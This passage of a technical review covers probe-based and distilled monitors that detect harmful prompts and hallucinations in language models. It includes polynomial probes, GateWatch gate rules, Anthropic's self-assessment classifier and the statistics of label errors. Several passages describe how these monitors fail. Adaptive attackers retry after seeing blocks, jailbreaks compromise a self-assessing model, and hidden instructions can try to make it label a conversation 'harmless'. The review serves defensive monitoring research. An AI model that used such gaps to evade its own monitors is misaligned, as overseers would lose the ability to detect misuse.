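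The repair is also unnecessary when the monitor is used on texts that resemble its training texts. On 12 public datasets of that kind, the attention probe had a slightly higher median AUROC (0.975) than the versions with maxima (0.969).

Random seeds, which set a probe's starting weights, had a smaller effect than architecture. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times and kept the run with the lowest error on a separate validation set. Compared with the median run, this reduced test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though typically by only 0.3. Choosing the best architecture instead of the linear mean reduced test error by 3.9 points. Some designs were much less stable. For a 20-head probe read out with maxima, the median run had an error of 7.6% and the chosen run 4.5%. The validation set often failed to identify the best run, so a developer who trains only once may get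 a poor probe without knowing it.

Deliberate attacks remained a problem for every monitor, including the language models. The rolling-means probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks. On disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Sending uncertain cases to a language model lowered the overall error further. The study covered only users' prompts, not Gemini's answers.

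### Does a larger student help?

A linear probe can't represent a rule in which one number in an activation matters only when another is high. A bilinear probe multiplies pairs of numbers, and a small neural network can combine them in more complicated ways. Both run the same computation on every input, although most inputs are easy.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, propose a polynomial that the monitor can evaluate one term at a time. With h̄ as the average activation over a prompt, the total is:

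P = w₀ + w₁·h̄ + Σ_k Σ_r λ_kr (u_kr·h̄)^k

Here k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The squared term adds interactions between pairs of numbers, the cubed term between triples, and so on. For activations with 4,096 numbers, the linear part has 4,097 parameters and each later term has 262,208. Giving every triple its own weight would take almost 69 billion parameters.

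Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial one term at a time, starting with the linear term and then the squared term. They freeze each term before training the next to improve on it, so the polynomial works as a classifier after any term. On each prompt, the monitor computes the linear score and stops if it is clearly high or low, for example above 0.9 or below 0.1. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again. On Gemma 3 27B, stopping early was about as accurate as using every term, and it used only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

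The table shows each kind of probe's F1 score for recognising harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a collection with many adversarial examples. The F1 score combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Bilinear | 88.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
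| Small network | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Small network with early exits | 88.4 | 85.2 | 87.3 | 83.8 |
| Polynomial | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe beats the linear probe by 0.0 to 1.4 points on average, with gains of up to 10% in accuracy for particular kinds of harm. The average gain is small compared with the effect of changing the prompts. All five probes on Gemma scored about 98 on prompts held back from the training collection, but about 88 on the separate test set. Differences between the two sets of prompts lowered scores by ten points, and changing the probe recovered at most one of those points. All five probes also used the mean activation. Averaging dilutes the signal from a short passage, and extra polynomial terms can do little to recover it.

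Comparisons with linear probes also depend on how carefully researchers trained those probes. On the 12 public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944 on the same data. They attribute the difference to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. A developer should probably start with a well-tuned linear probe, then work on pooling and data before making the classifier bigger.

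### Rules with five logic gates

Students can also be much smaller. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a rule of a few logic gates, such as "feature A or feature B, but not feature C". The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often describe these features in words, such as "offers of free things", so people can read the whole rule.

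For each feature, GateWatch records whether it is active at the last token, at any token, and at two or more tokens. It keeps the features whose activity differs most between positive and negative training examples. It then builds rules in three ways: by searching logical formulas, by converting a trained linear classifier into gates and pruning them, and by training a network of gates directly. One rule for sorting support tickets between IT and personnel departments joins two features with an "or". It was 76.7% accurate, compared with 70.8% for the best conventional probe.

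Across 24 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, the rules from the formula search averaged 80.5% accuracy, using an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates. A probe on all 16,384 features averaged 81.7%, and the best probes on raw activations averaged 83.8%. The 1.2-point gap between the rules and the full feature probe is within the margin of error. Each rule needs about 26 kilobytes of memory instead of 115 megabytes, but most of that saving comes from not running the full autoencoder. A logistic regression on raw activations also avoids the autoencoder, and it needs only about four times as much memory as a rule.

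The accuracy comparison also favours GateWatch because its rules could use all 42 layers and every token, while the other probes used only the last token at layer 20. When Spanioli and David restricted the rules to that layer and token, the rules trailed the full feature probe by 7.6 points. Giving them all layers and then all tokens recovered most of the loss. On the features GateWatch had selected, conventional classifiers scored 80.4% to 80.6%, no better than the gates. Using logical rules therefore reduces accuracy very little, and access to more of the activations explains much of the result.

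The rules do best when the label depends on particular concepts. They beat the full feature probe by 2.6 points on tasks such as detecting spam and clickbait, but trailed it by 5.6 points on tasks about relations between statements, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Many oversight checks also concern such relations, including whether a passage supports an answer. The rules count a feature as active if it is active at any token, which amounts to taking a maximum over tokens. This may cause false alarms on very long texts, which these benchmarks do not test.

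Small rules are most useful to a service that runs many monitors at once. With 1,000 rules reading all layers and tokens, a server kept 97% to 98% of its normal output. With 1,000 small networks or full feature probes, it kept 66% to 81%. With plain logistic regression running on the same efficient software as the rules, it kept 95% to 96%, so the rules' main advantage over a linear probe is that people can read them.

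### A student that writes its verdict

A developer can also train the monitored model itself to write out a prediction of the costly check's verdict. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. After Claude responds to a user, the system adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then writes whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

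Self-assessment adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. While generating text, a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache, and the assessment reuses them. After a conversation of 10,000 tokens, self-assessment might add 60 tokens, while a separate judge would have to process all 10,000. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that the extra computation in live use is under 2%. Even so, for a model with 7 billion parameters, 60 tokens take 840 billion operations, about ten thousand times as many as a linear probe needs to score the whole conversation.

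Claude learned the task by distillation. According to 凤凰网, a stronger teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the full safety rules to write example assessments. Anthropic trained Claude to imitate them, computing the loss only on the assessment so that Claude did not learn to produce the harmful text in the conversation. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for a valid format, the right verdict and categories, correct reporting of refusals, and a priority score close to the teacher's.

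At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't count harm that both miss. Since June 2026, the system has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

Unlike a probe, self-assessment gives reviewers a reason and a priority as well as a score, and it can draw on the model's general understanding of harm. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from training, Claude caught these harms almost as often as before. Self-assessment also improves with model size. Across four sizes, the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% to 96%, so a probe might work better for a small model.

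However, the developer has to train the monitored model itself, while a probe leaves it unchanged. The assessment also comes only after the response, too late to stop a harmful answer partway through. When used as a real-time filter, it reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which attempts it blocked and try again. Anthropic therefore runs it without showing users the results, and groups the flags by customer each night for review.

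The assessment also comes from the same model that a jailbreak may have just compromised. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency and recommends keeping separate controls that the model's output cannot override. A probe is not fully independent either, since a jailbreak changes the activations it reads. But a user can't simply instruct a probe to write "harmless", as they could try to do with Claude by hiding the instruction earlier in the conversation it assesses.

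## Measuring what is lost, and the errors copied from the check

Most studies of distilled monitors report how well the monitor predicts the results of the check it was distilled from. Users care more about how often the monitor is wrong, which also depends on how often the check is wrong and whether the monitor has learned to repeat the check's mistakes.

### Three error rates

Let c be the share of cases on which the check is wrong, d the share on which the monitor's verdict differs from the check's, and m the share on which the monitor is wrong. There are only two possible verdicts, so a monitor that departs from a wrong verdict must be right. If b is the share of cases where that happens, the monitor's errors consist of the check's remaining mistakes plus the departures that spoiled a correct verdict:

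m = (c − b) + (d − b) = c + d − 2b

Since b can't be negative or larger than either c or d, the monitor's error rate has limits on both sides:

|c − d| ≤ m ≤ c + d

If the check is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases and the monitor disagrees with it on 80, the monitor's error rate is between 2% and 18%, depending on how many of those 80 the check got wrong.

| Departures that correct the check | Departures that add an error | Monitor's errors | Error rate |
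|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 2% |
| 40 | 40 | 100 | 10% |
| 8 | 72 | 164 | 16.4% |
| 0 | 80 | 180 | 18% |

The 16.4% row assumes that the monitor's departures from the check are unrelated to the check's mistakes, so only a tenth of them correct a mistake. To be more accurate than the check, the monitor must be right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. A monitor that matched the check on every case would have the same 10% error rate as the check.

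A student sometimes outperforms the check it was meant to replace, as PINOSE's probe did with a live sampling check. This is probably because random mistakes in the check's verdicts average out in training, as they do for noisy entropy labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites a more general result, proved in 2015, that when label errors are random, the classifier with the best possible AUROC on the corrupted labels also has the best possible AUROC on clean ones. Random errors therefore raise the number of labels a developer needs without changing what the probe should learn. Systematic mistakes, such as a web search's regular failure to confirm obscure facts, don't average out, so a good student copies them.

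A developer can find out whether the monitor or the check is more accurate without knowing the truth about all 1,000 cases. The difference in their error rates, m − c, equals d − 2b, which depends only on the 80 cases where the verdicts differ. If people review those 80 and find that 50 are corrections, the monitor makes 20 fewer errors than the check. The developer still won't know how many errors the two share, because those are all among the 920 cases where the verdicts match.

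### How wrong labels distort the AUROC

Mistakes in the check's verdicts also affect test scores. Let α be the share of answers labelled bad that are really good, and β the share labelled good that are really bad. If the mislabelling is random, a monitor with a true AUROC of A will have a measured AUROC of:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(A − 0.5)

If α = β = 10% and the true AUROC is 0.95, the measured AUROC is 0.86. The measured AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one answer labelled bad and one labelled good, in which the monitor's ranking matches the labels. In 81% of pairs both labels are right, and the ranking matches them 95% of the time. In 1% both labels are wrong, and the ranking matches them 5% of the time. In the other 18% the answers are actually both good or both bad, and the ranking matches the labels half the time. The total is 0.7695 + 0.0005 + 0.09, or 0.86, and even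 a perfect monitor would score 0.90.

If the developer knows α and β, the formula also works in reverse. In *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), companies flip some of their own labels at a known rate to protect customers' privacy, and a central server then uses the reversed formula to get a good estimate of the true AUROC.

With enough test data, random errors also leave the ranking of the monitors unchanged, because they shrink every monitor's score toward 0.5 by the same factor. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that this no longer holds when the label errors are related to the scores being tested. They labelled the same answers in seven ways and used each set of labels to test eight measures of uncertainty. Answer length was competitive with proper measures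 at predicting errors when the labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, but it ranked last when they came from a model judge. Overlap scores tend to be lower for long answers even when the answers are right, so a measure that rates long answers as less certain does better by predicting the labeller's mistakes.

A distilled monitor is especially vulnerable to this problem because its training rewards it for predicting the check's mistakes. For example, suppose two monitors are trained on a check that mislabels 10% of each class, then tested on equal numbers of good and bad answers. The first reproduces every verdict, so its AUROC is 1.00 against the check's labels but 0.90 against the true labels. The second has learned none of the check's mistakes, and its AUROC is 0.86 against the check's labels but 0.95 against the true ones. A developer who chose the monitor that best matched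 the check would pick the first, even though the second is better at separating good answers from bad.

The probes of Obeso and colleagues may have copied errors from their web-search labels. If a fifth of all entities are wrong, the search's error rates in the test with planted errors make α about 44% and β about 5%. If mistakes at those rates were random, even a perfect monitor would score an AUROC of only 0.75 against the search's labels. The probes scored 0.87 to 0.91 on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Either the search was more accurate on ordinary answers than on planted errors, or the probes had learned to predict some of its mistakes, or both. Only labels from another source, such as human reviewers, would show which.

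### When harm is rare

How often a monitor agrees with the check is a poor measure of the monitor's quality when nearly all cases are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful and the check classifies every request correctly. A monitor that never flags anything would agree with the check on 99.9% of requests. The table compares this monitor with three that would be of some use.

| Monitor | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Verdicts matching the check | Flags that are right |
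|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 99.90% | none |
| Catches 80%, false-positive rate 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 98.98% | 7% |
| Catches 60%, false-positive rate 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 99.86% | 38% |
| Catches 40%, false-positive rate 0.01% | 400 | 100 | 99.93% | 80% |

Two of the three useful monitors match the check less often than the one that does nothing. A better way to compare monitors is to fix the false-positive rate at a level acceptable for the service and report the share of harmful cases each one catches. The acceptable rate depends on what happens after a flag. Sending 10,000 harmless requests to a second automated check may be fine, but refusing them probably isn't.

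A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at these rates, as the probes for high-stakes conversations showed. If the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines the detection rate.

| AUROC | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

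Real scores rarely follow such tidy curves, so a developer has to measure the detection rate directly, which takes many harmless examples. With 1,000 of them, a monitor whose true false-positive rate is 0.1% has a 37% chance of raising no false alarms, which would make the rate look like zero. With 100,000, it should raise about 100, give or take 20.

The check's mistakes do the most damage here. Suppose the check misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In the same million requests, it flags 900 harmful and 9,990 harmless ones, so 92% of the requests it labels harmful are harmless. If those mistakes are random, a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.95 would have a measured AUROC of 0.54 under the formula.

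The practical remedy is to build the test set from human-confirmed harmful cases and a large sample of harmless traffic. The harmful cases give the detection rate and the harmless traffic gives the false-positive rate, and neither rate depends on how rare harm is in live use. Without human confirmation, a detection rate measures fidelity to whatever supplied the labels. The 78% for Claude's self-assessment, for example, measures agreement with another classifier.

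### Confident errors

Agreement among samples measures how uncertain a model is, so a wrong answer that the model gives every time passes the check. The label used to train an entropy probe then puts this answer in the same class as facts the model has learned correctly.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated these confident errors on science and trivia questions. They took each model's most probable answer, sampled 15 more, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. For each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they built two test sets of equal size. The errors in one set were all self-consistent, while those in the other came from questions where the samples did not all agree. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and subjects.

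| Detector | Errors with some disagreement | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Correctness probe, familiar questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Correctness probe, unfamiliar questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Correctness probe with a second model's activations, familiar questions | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on these errors almost by definition, since the researchers selected errors that showed no disagreement. Its score can fall below 0.5 because some of the right answers vary a little and so look riskier than the wrong ones. Correctness probes still work on these errors, though less well than on others. This result is more informative, because it means the activations must contain some trace that usually distinguishes a confident error from a right answer.

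Larger models made fewer errors overall. But across Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, the number of confident errors on science questions stayed level or rose slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Agreement labels may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes as models improve.

The detector in the last row of the table passes the answer through a second model, trains a probe on that model's activations, and takes a weighted average of that probe's score and the original probe's. This helps because models seldom share confident errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a confident error. Much of the gain comes from using a larger model, though. On science answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the original probe scored 0.825, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored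 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879. The second model also has to process every answer. Even one with 3 billion parameters, which raised the score to 0.845, needs about 6 billion operations per token, so the method's compute is closer to that of a small judge model than to that of the original probe, which adds almost none.

Popular misconceptions produce many confident errors, which the 817 questions in TruthfulQA are designed to elicit. For four models on these questions, *The Confidence Manifold* reports scores of 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy (0.58 for Qwen2 7B) and 0.80 to 0.94 for correctness probes. The probes' advantage is specific to misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, asking Qwen2 7B whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as a classifier on its activations.

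Those probes were applied to right and wrong answers supplied with the questions, not answers the model had written, which probably makes the task easier. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also generalized poorly, averaging 0.39 to 0.66 on the three ordinary sets, depending on the model. Probes trained on several sets together and tested on one left out did better, averaging 0.73 to 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. A developer who wants a correctness probe to catch misconceptions should therefore train it on both misconceptions and other kinds of question.

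Some confident errors contradict facts the model can state correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model answered correctly every time when asked directly, then changed the wording around each question until the model answered incorrectly. The model was often highly certain of the wrong answer. Methods for reducing hallucinations that worked well on average did disproportionately badly on these cases, and probes trained specifically on them did 1% to 5% better than the general methods. Even this small gain depends on labels that mark such answers as wrong, which agreement labels do not do.

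### How far agreement predicts correctness in newer models

Several studies from 2026 test agreement on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1, asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Agreement among the answers to a question had a rank correlation of 0.20 to 0.59 with whether the majority answer was right (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

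The largest of the three models gave the most consistent answers, but its consistency was the least informative about whether they were correct. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of its sampled answers matched in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. A small follow-up with Claude models found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached the same level of agreement.

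These percentages shouldn't be applied to everyday questions, because GPQA Diamond is deliberately hard and some of its answer keys may be wrong. The multiple-choice format also inflates agreement. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on 48 questions fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of its consistency came from favoring certain positions in the list.

The follow-up is also relevant to panels of different models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as chance would predict. Tan and colleagues found a much lower overlap of 9.6%, but they measured the share of one model's errors that a second model consistently repeated, and included questions the second model got right. Their questions also were not multiple choice.

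For a developer who is labelling data, taking more samples makes the entropy estimate more precise, but it can't turn a confident error into an uncertain one. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each GPQA Diamond question from two small models. A majority vote was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B, because when a model's most likely answer is wrong, more votes make that answer more certain to win. Average accuracy still rose slightly, since the questions that gained tended to gain a lot. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

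Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of a model's agreement on wrong answers can be explained by a fixed preference for one of them. For each question, they estimated the model's preferences from some batches of samples, simulated independent draws with those preferences, and compared the result with a held-out batch. The simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement in five open models. For GPT-4.1 it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, though the GPT-4.1 answers came from the students' varied prompts, which may account for the difference. A fixed preference is a property of the model and the question, so a probe could in principle detect it, but the probe can't learn from entropy labels that the preferred answer is wrong.

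Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the answers of two Qwen3 models with written reasoning turned on and off, which kept the parameters the same. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten combinations of model and question set. For the 32-billion-parameter model on one set of competition mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

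| Model and questions | AUROC of agreement, reasoning off | AUROC of agreement, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3 8B, four other sets | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3 32B, MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3 32B, four other sets | 0.893 | 0.830 |

Agreement is still a strong signal for reasoning models in this table, especially on mathematics. Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37% to 14%. The service therefore makes fewer mistakes with reasoning, though agreement is somewhat worse at identifying those that remain.

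A monitor may also need retraining when a developer turns reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier that combined six signals counted a high probability on the answer's tokens in favour of the answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. Althoubi suggests that by the time the model answers, its written reasoning has already committed it to that answer, so the probability mostly reflects how firmly it is committed.

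### Combining entropy with correctness

If correctness probes catch some of the confident errors that agreement misses, it makes sense to use both. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (March 2026), Phillips and colleagues tested this combination on four small models. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its risk score is below a threshold. They used one set of questions to choose each threshold, aiming to keep the error rate among the given answers below a target such as 10%, and then measured the actual error rate on another set.

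The two signals overlap only partly. The table shows their AUROCs on TriviaQA and the rank correlation between them.

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe, AUROC | 0.888 | 0.813 | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| Semantic entropy, AUROC | 0.844 | 0.884 | 0.823 | 0.752 |
| Correlation between the two | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of almost exactly zero, which limits how far a system can reduce its error rate by withholding high-entropy answers. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those are wrong. A system that gives only these 400 answers has an error rate of 15%, and no entropy threshold can lower it because the answers are tied. A correctness probe can rank them. If the 200 it scores as most likely to be correct include only 10 errors, the system can give only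 those and have an error rate of 5%. Ministral had a similar problem on biomedical questions. No entropy-based score could bring the error rate down to 15% without the system declining nearly every question, but scores that included the correctness probe could.

Phillips and colleagues used logistic regression to combine one entropy-based score with the correctness probe's score. Averaged over the four models, the combination generally detected errors better than the entropy-based score alone and kept actual error rates closer to their targets. The clearest exception was full semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions, where adding the probe did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets. The combination also works with an entropy probe in place of sampling, in which case the service needs only the activations from a single run.

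Such gains may not carry over to unfamiliar questions. Althoubi's combination of six signals improved on plain agreement by 0.012 AUROC on average when the test included the question set used to fit it. On the four other sets, the average gain was zero. The signals and models differ from those in the selective-prediction study, but a developer should still test any combination on questions from a new source before relying on it.

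### A wider comparison of probes

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, May 2026) compared 22 ways of detecting hallucinations on Llama 3.3 70B, and a smaller selection on eleven other models. It showed that some popular test sets are nearly useless for testing such methods. Four of its six sets supply both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a program that only compared the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. One of the paper's own probes scored 0.96 there, but 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

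The table compares three of the methods on Llama 3.3 70B. The correctness probe is SAPLMA, a 2023 design that reads a single layer at the last token.

| Method | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | HaluBench (questions on many subjects) | RAGTruth (answers from documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy probe | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Correctness probe | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten extra samples | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

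Across twelve models, the correctness probe averaged 0.71 on TruthfulQA and 0.88 on HaluBench, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.54 and 0.56. These are the clearest results so far in favour of correctness labels, but they probably overstate the benefit. An automated judge labelled HaluBench, so the correctness probe was trained and tested on verdicts from the same judge, while the entropy probe was trained on different labels. The wording comparison also scored 0.69 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 on HaluBench, so part of the correctness probe's advantage may come from surface features of the text.

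Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. On TruthfulQA, the correctness probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.66 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study and 0.92 in *The Confidence Manifold*. *The Confidence Manifold* searched all layers and found the best one about halfway through the network, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu used activations from later layers and ran the models at reduced numerical precision. Either difference could have affected the scores. The two probes are of the same general kind, yet the 0.26 gap between them is larger than most gaps between methods in this field.

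### Choosing what to train on

A developer should distil the check when its verdict is the best available definition of the target. For example, the only way to tell whether a conversation breaks a company's policy is to apply the policy carefully. Distillation also makes sense when the check's mistakes are mostly random, since a student can average them out, and when nobody knows the right answers to users' questions.

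Correctness labels are better than agreement labels for catching false statements, when a developer can get them, because agreement labels mark confident errors as safe. A few hundred correctness labels may be enough. *The Confidence Manifold* averaged the activations of right answers and of wrong answers, then scored each new answer by which average it was closer to. With 400 labelled examples, this gave an AUROC of 0.907 for Qwen2 7B on TruthfulQA. The labels need to cover several kinds of question, because probes trained on one set of questions transfer badly to others.

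Using both kinds of label best suits a service that must keep its error rate low and has known answers for only some of its questions. It could train an entropy probe on a large, varied collection of unlabelled questions and a correctness probe on the smaller set with known answers, then use held-out answers from that set to combine the scores and choose the threshold. The entropy probe might help most on unfamiliar questions, where Kossen and colleagues found that it beat a correctness probe trained on other question sets. But that comparison used older models, and none of these studies compares an entropy probe with a correctness probe trained on a deliberately broad mix of questions that includes popular misconceptions.

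## Whether the monitor reads the model's state or only the text

A model's activations encode both the text it is processing and whatever the model has computed about that text. A probe can therefore score well by detecting the topic, the question type or a familiar phrase, as probably happened with the yes/no questions in BioASQ. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe that only separates the two subjects will predict the model's errors fairly well on a test that mixes them. But it will also flag history questions that the model answers correctly, and it will be useless on a test about history alone.

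Whether a monitor needs more than the text depends on the check it is trained to reproduce. If the check is a judge that reads only the conversation, a good enough text classifier could reproduce its verdicts without activations. Agreement among a model's samples depends on the model as well as the text. A text classifier can learn which kinds of question make the model unsure, but it can't tell from the text whether the model learned a particular fact.

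### Classifiers that see only words

The simplest control is a classifier trained on the same labels without activations. Researchers often use TF-IDF, which counts the words and word pairs in a text and gives less weight to those that appear in most texts. A logistic regression then predicts the label from the weighted counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence about a model's internal state only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline that doesn't use activations. Its other baselines include always guessing the most common label and using simple features such as the question's length and subject. A developer should choose the probe's layer on separate data, because the best of 30 layers on the test set will look good partly by luck.

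Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts a model's errors. They used a text embedder to turn each question into a vector, then trained a classifier on the vectors to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The embedder has only 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many facts, so the predictions must come mostly from the subject and form of the question. The classifier still had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six question sets.

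Seo and colleagues then split some of the sets so that the training and test questions covered different subjects. The table shows the AUROC for two of these sets.

| Question set | Subjects in training and test | Text embedder | Probe on Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short answers) | Shared | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel | Separate | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Explain (long answers) | Shared | 0.69 | 0.85 |
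| Explain | Separate | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The probe's score fell by 0.16 to 0.18 when the subjects changed, so much of its original score probably came from subject matter. The probe still beat the embedder, by more than before on ParaRel and by less on Explain. On ParaRel with separate subjects, a much simpler signal from the model did slightly better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.73. To get this signal, Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens.

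### When the surface and the label come apart

A probe can match a text classifier's score without relying on wording. A stricter test changes either the wording or the label while keeping the other fixed.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, did both with probes for harmful prompts. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of ordinary requests. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of held-out prompts from the same collections. Naive Bayes, a basic method that compares how often each word appears in harmful and harmless prompts, usually scored above 95%.

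The researchers next had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt but keep the structure, so that a request for bomb-making instructions became one for bread-making instructions. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded them, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless, so the phrasing had caused most of the false alarms. The probes also responded to particular words, and flagged 40% to 80% of a set of innocent questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

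The probes also missed real harm in unfamiliar wording. On two collections of harmful prompts that were not in the training data, they caught between 0% and 43%. Much of this failure is due to the training data. If every harmful prompt comes from one collection and every harmless prompt from another, a probe can separate them by writing style alone, and training doesn't push it to learn anything else. McKenzie and colleagues removed examples that a word-counting classifier could sort, which makes this shortcut harder to learn.

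### Another model's activations

A text classifier may do worse than a probe simply because it interprets text poorly. To control for this, researchers can run the same question through a different language model and train a probe on that model's activations to predict the first model's errors. The second model also processes the question's meaning, but its activations can't contain the first model's internal uncertainty.

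Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Masked by Consensus* on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, reading the activations before the model answered. On complete test sets, a probe on another model usually predicted the target model's errors about as well as a probe on the target model itself. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe on another model could succeed by predicting its own model's errors, which were mostly the same as the target model's.

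The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, each model's own activations now had a small advantage. When the comparison included a 32-billion-parameter model, the average lead on TriviaQA and HotpotQA was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, and it appeared from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. On mathematics, neither source of activations had a consistent lead at any depth. This fits the idea that a model's internal state contains information about whether it has learned a fact, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem can be detected from the internal state of any model that processes it.

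Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of the question a probe needs. They kept only its nouns and named entities, put them into a sentence of the form "This text discusses...", and had the original model process that sentence. They then used a probe on the resulting activations to predict whether the model would answer the full question correctly. This probe recovered 54% to 75% of the original probe's advantage over guessing on the three factual sets, and 76% on MATH. For example, if the original probe had an AUROC of 0.80, recovering 75% would mean 0.725. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC fell to 0.49, no better than guessing.

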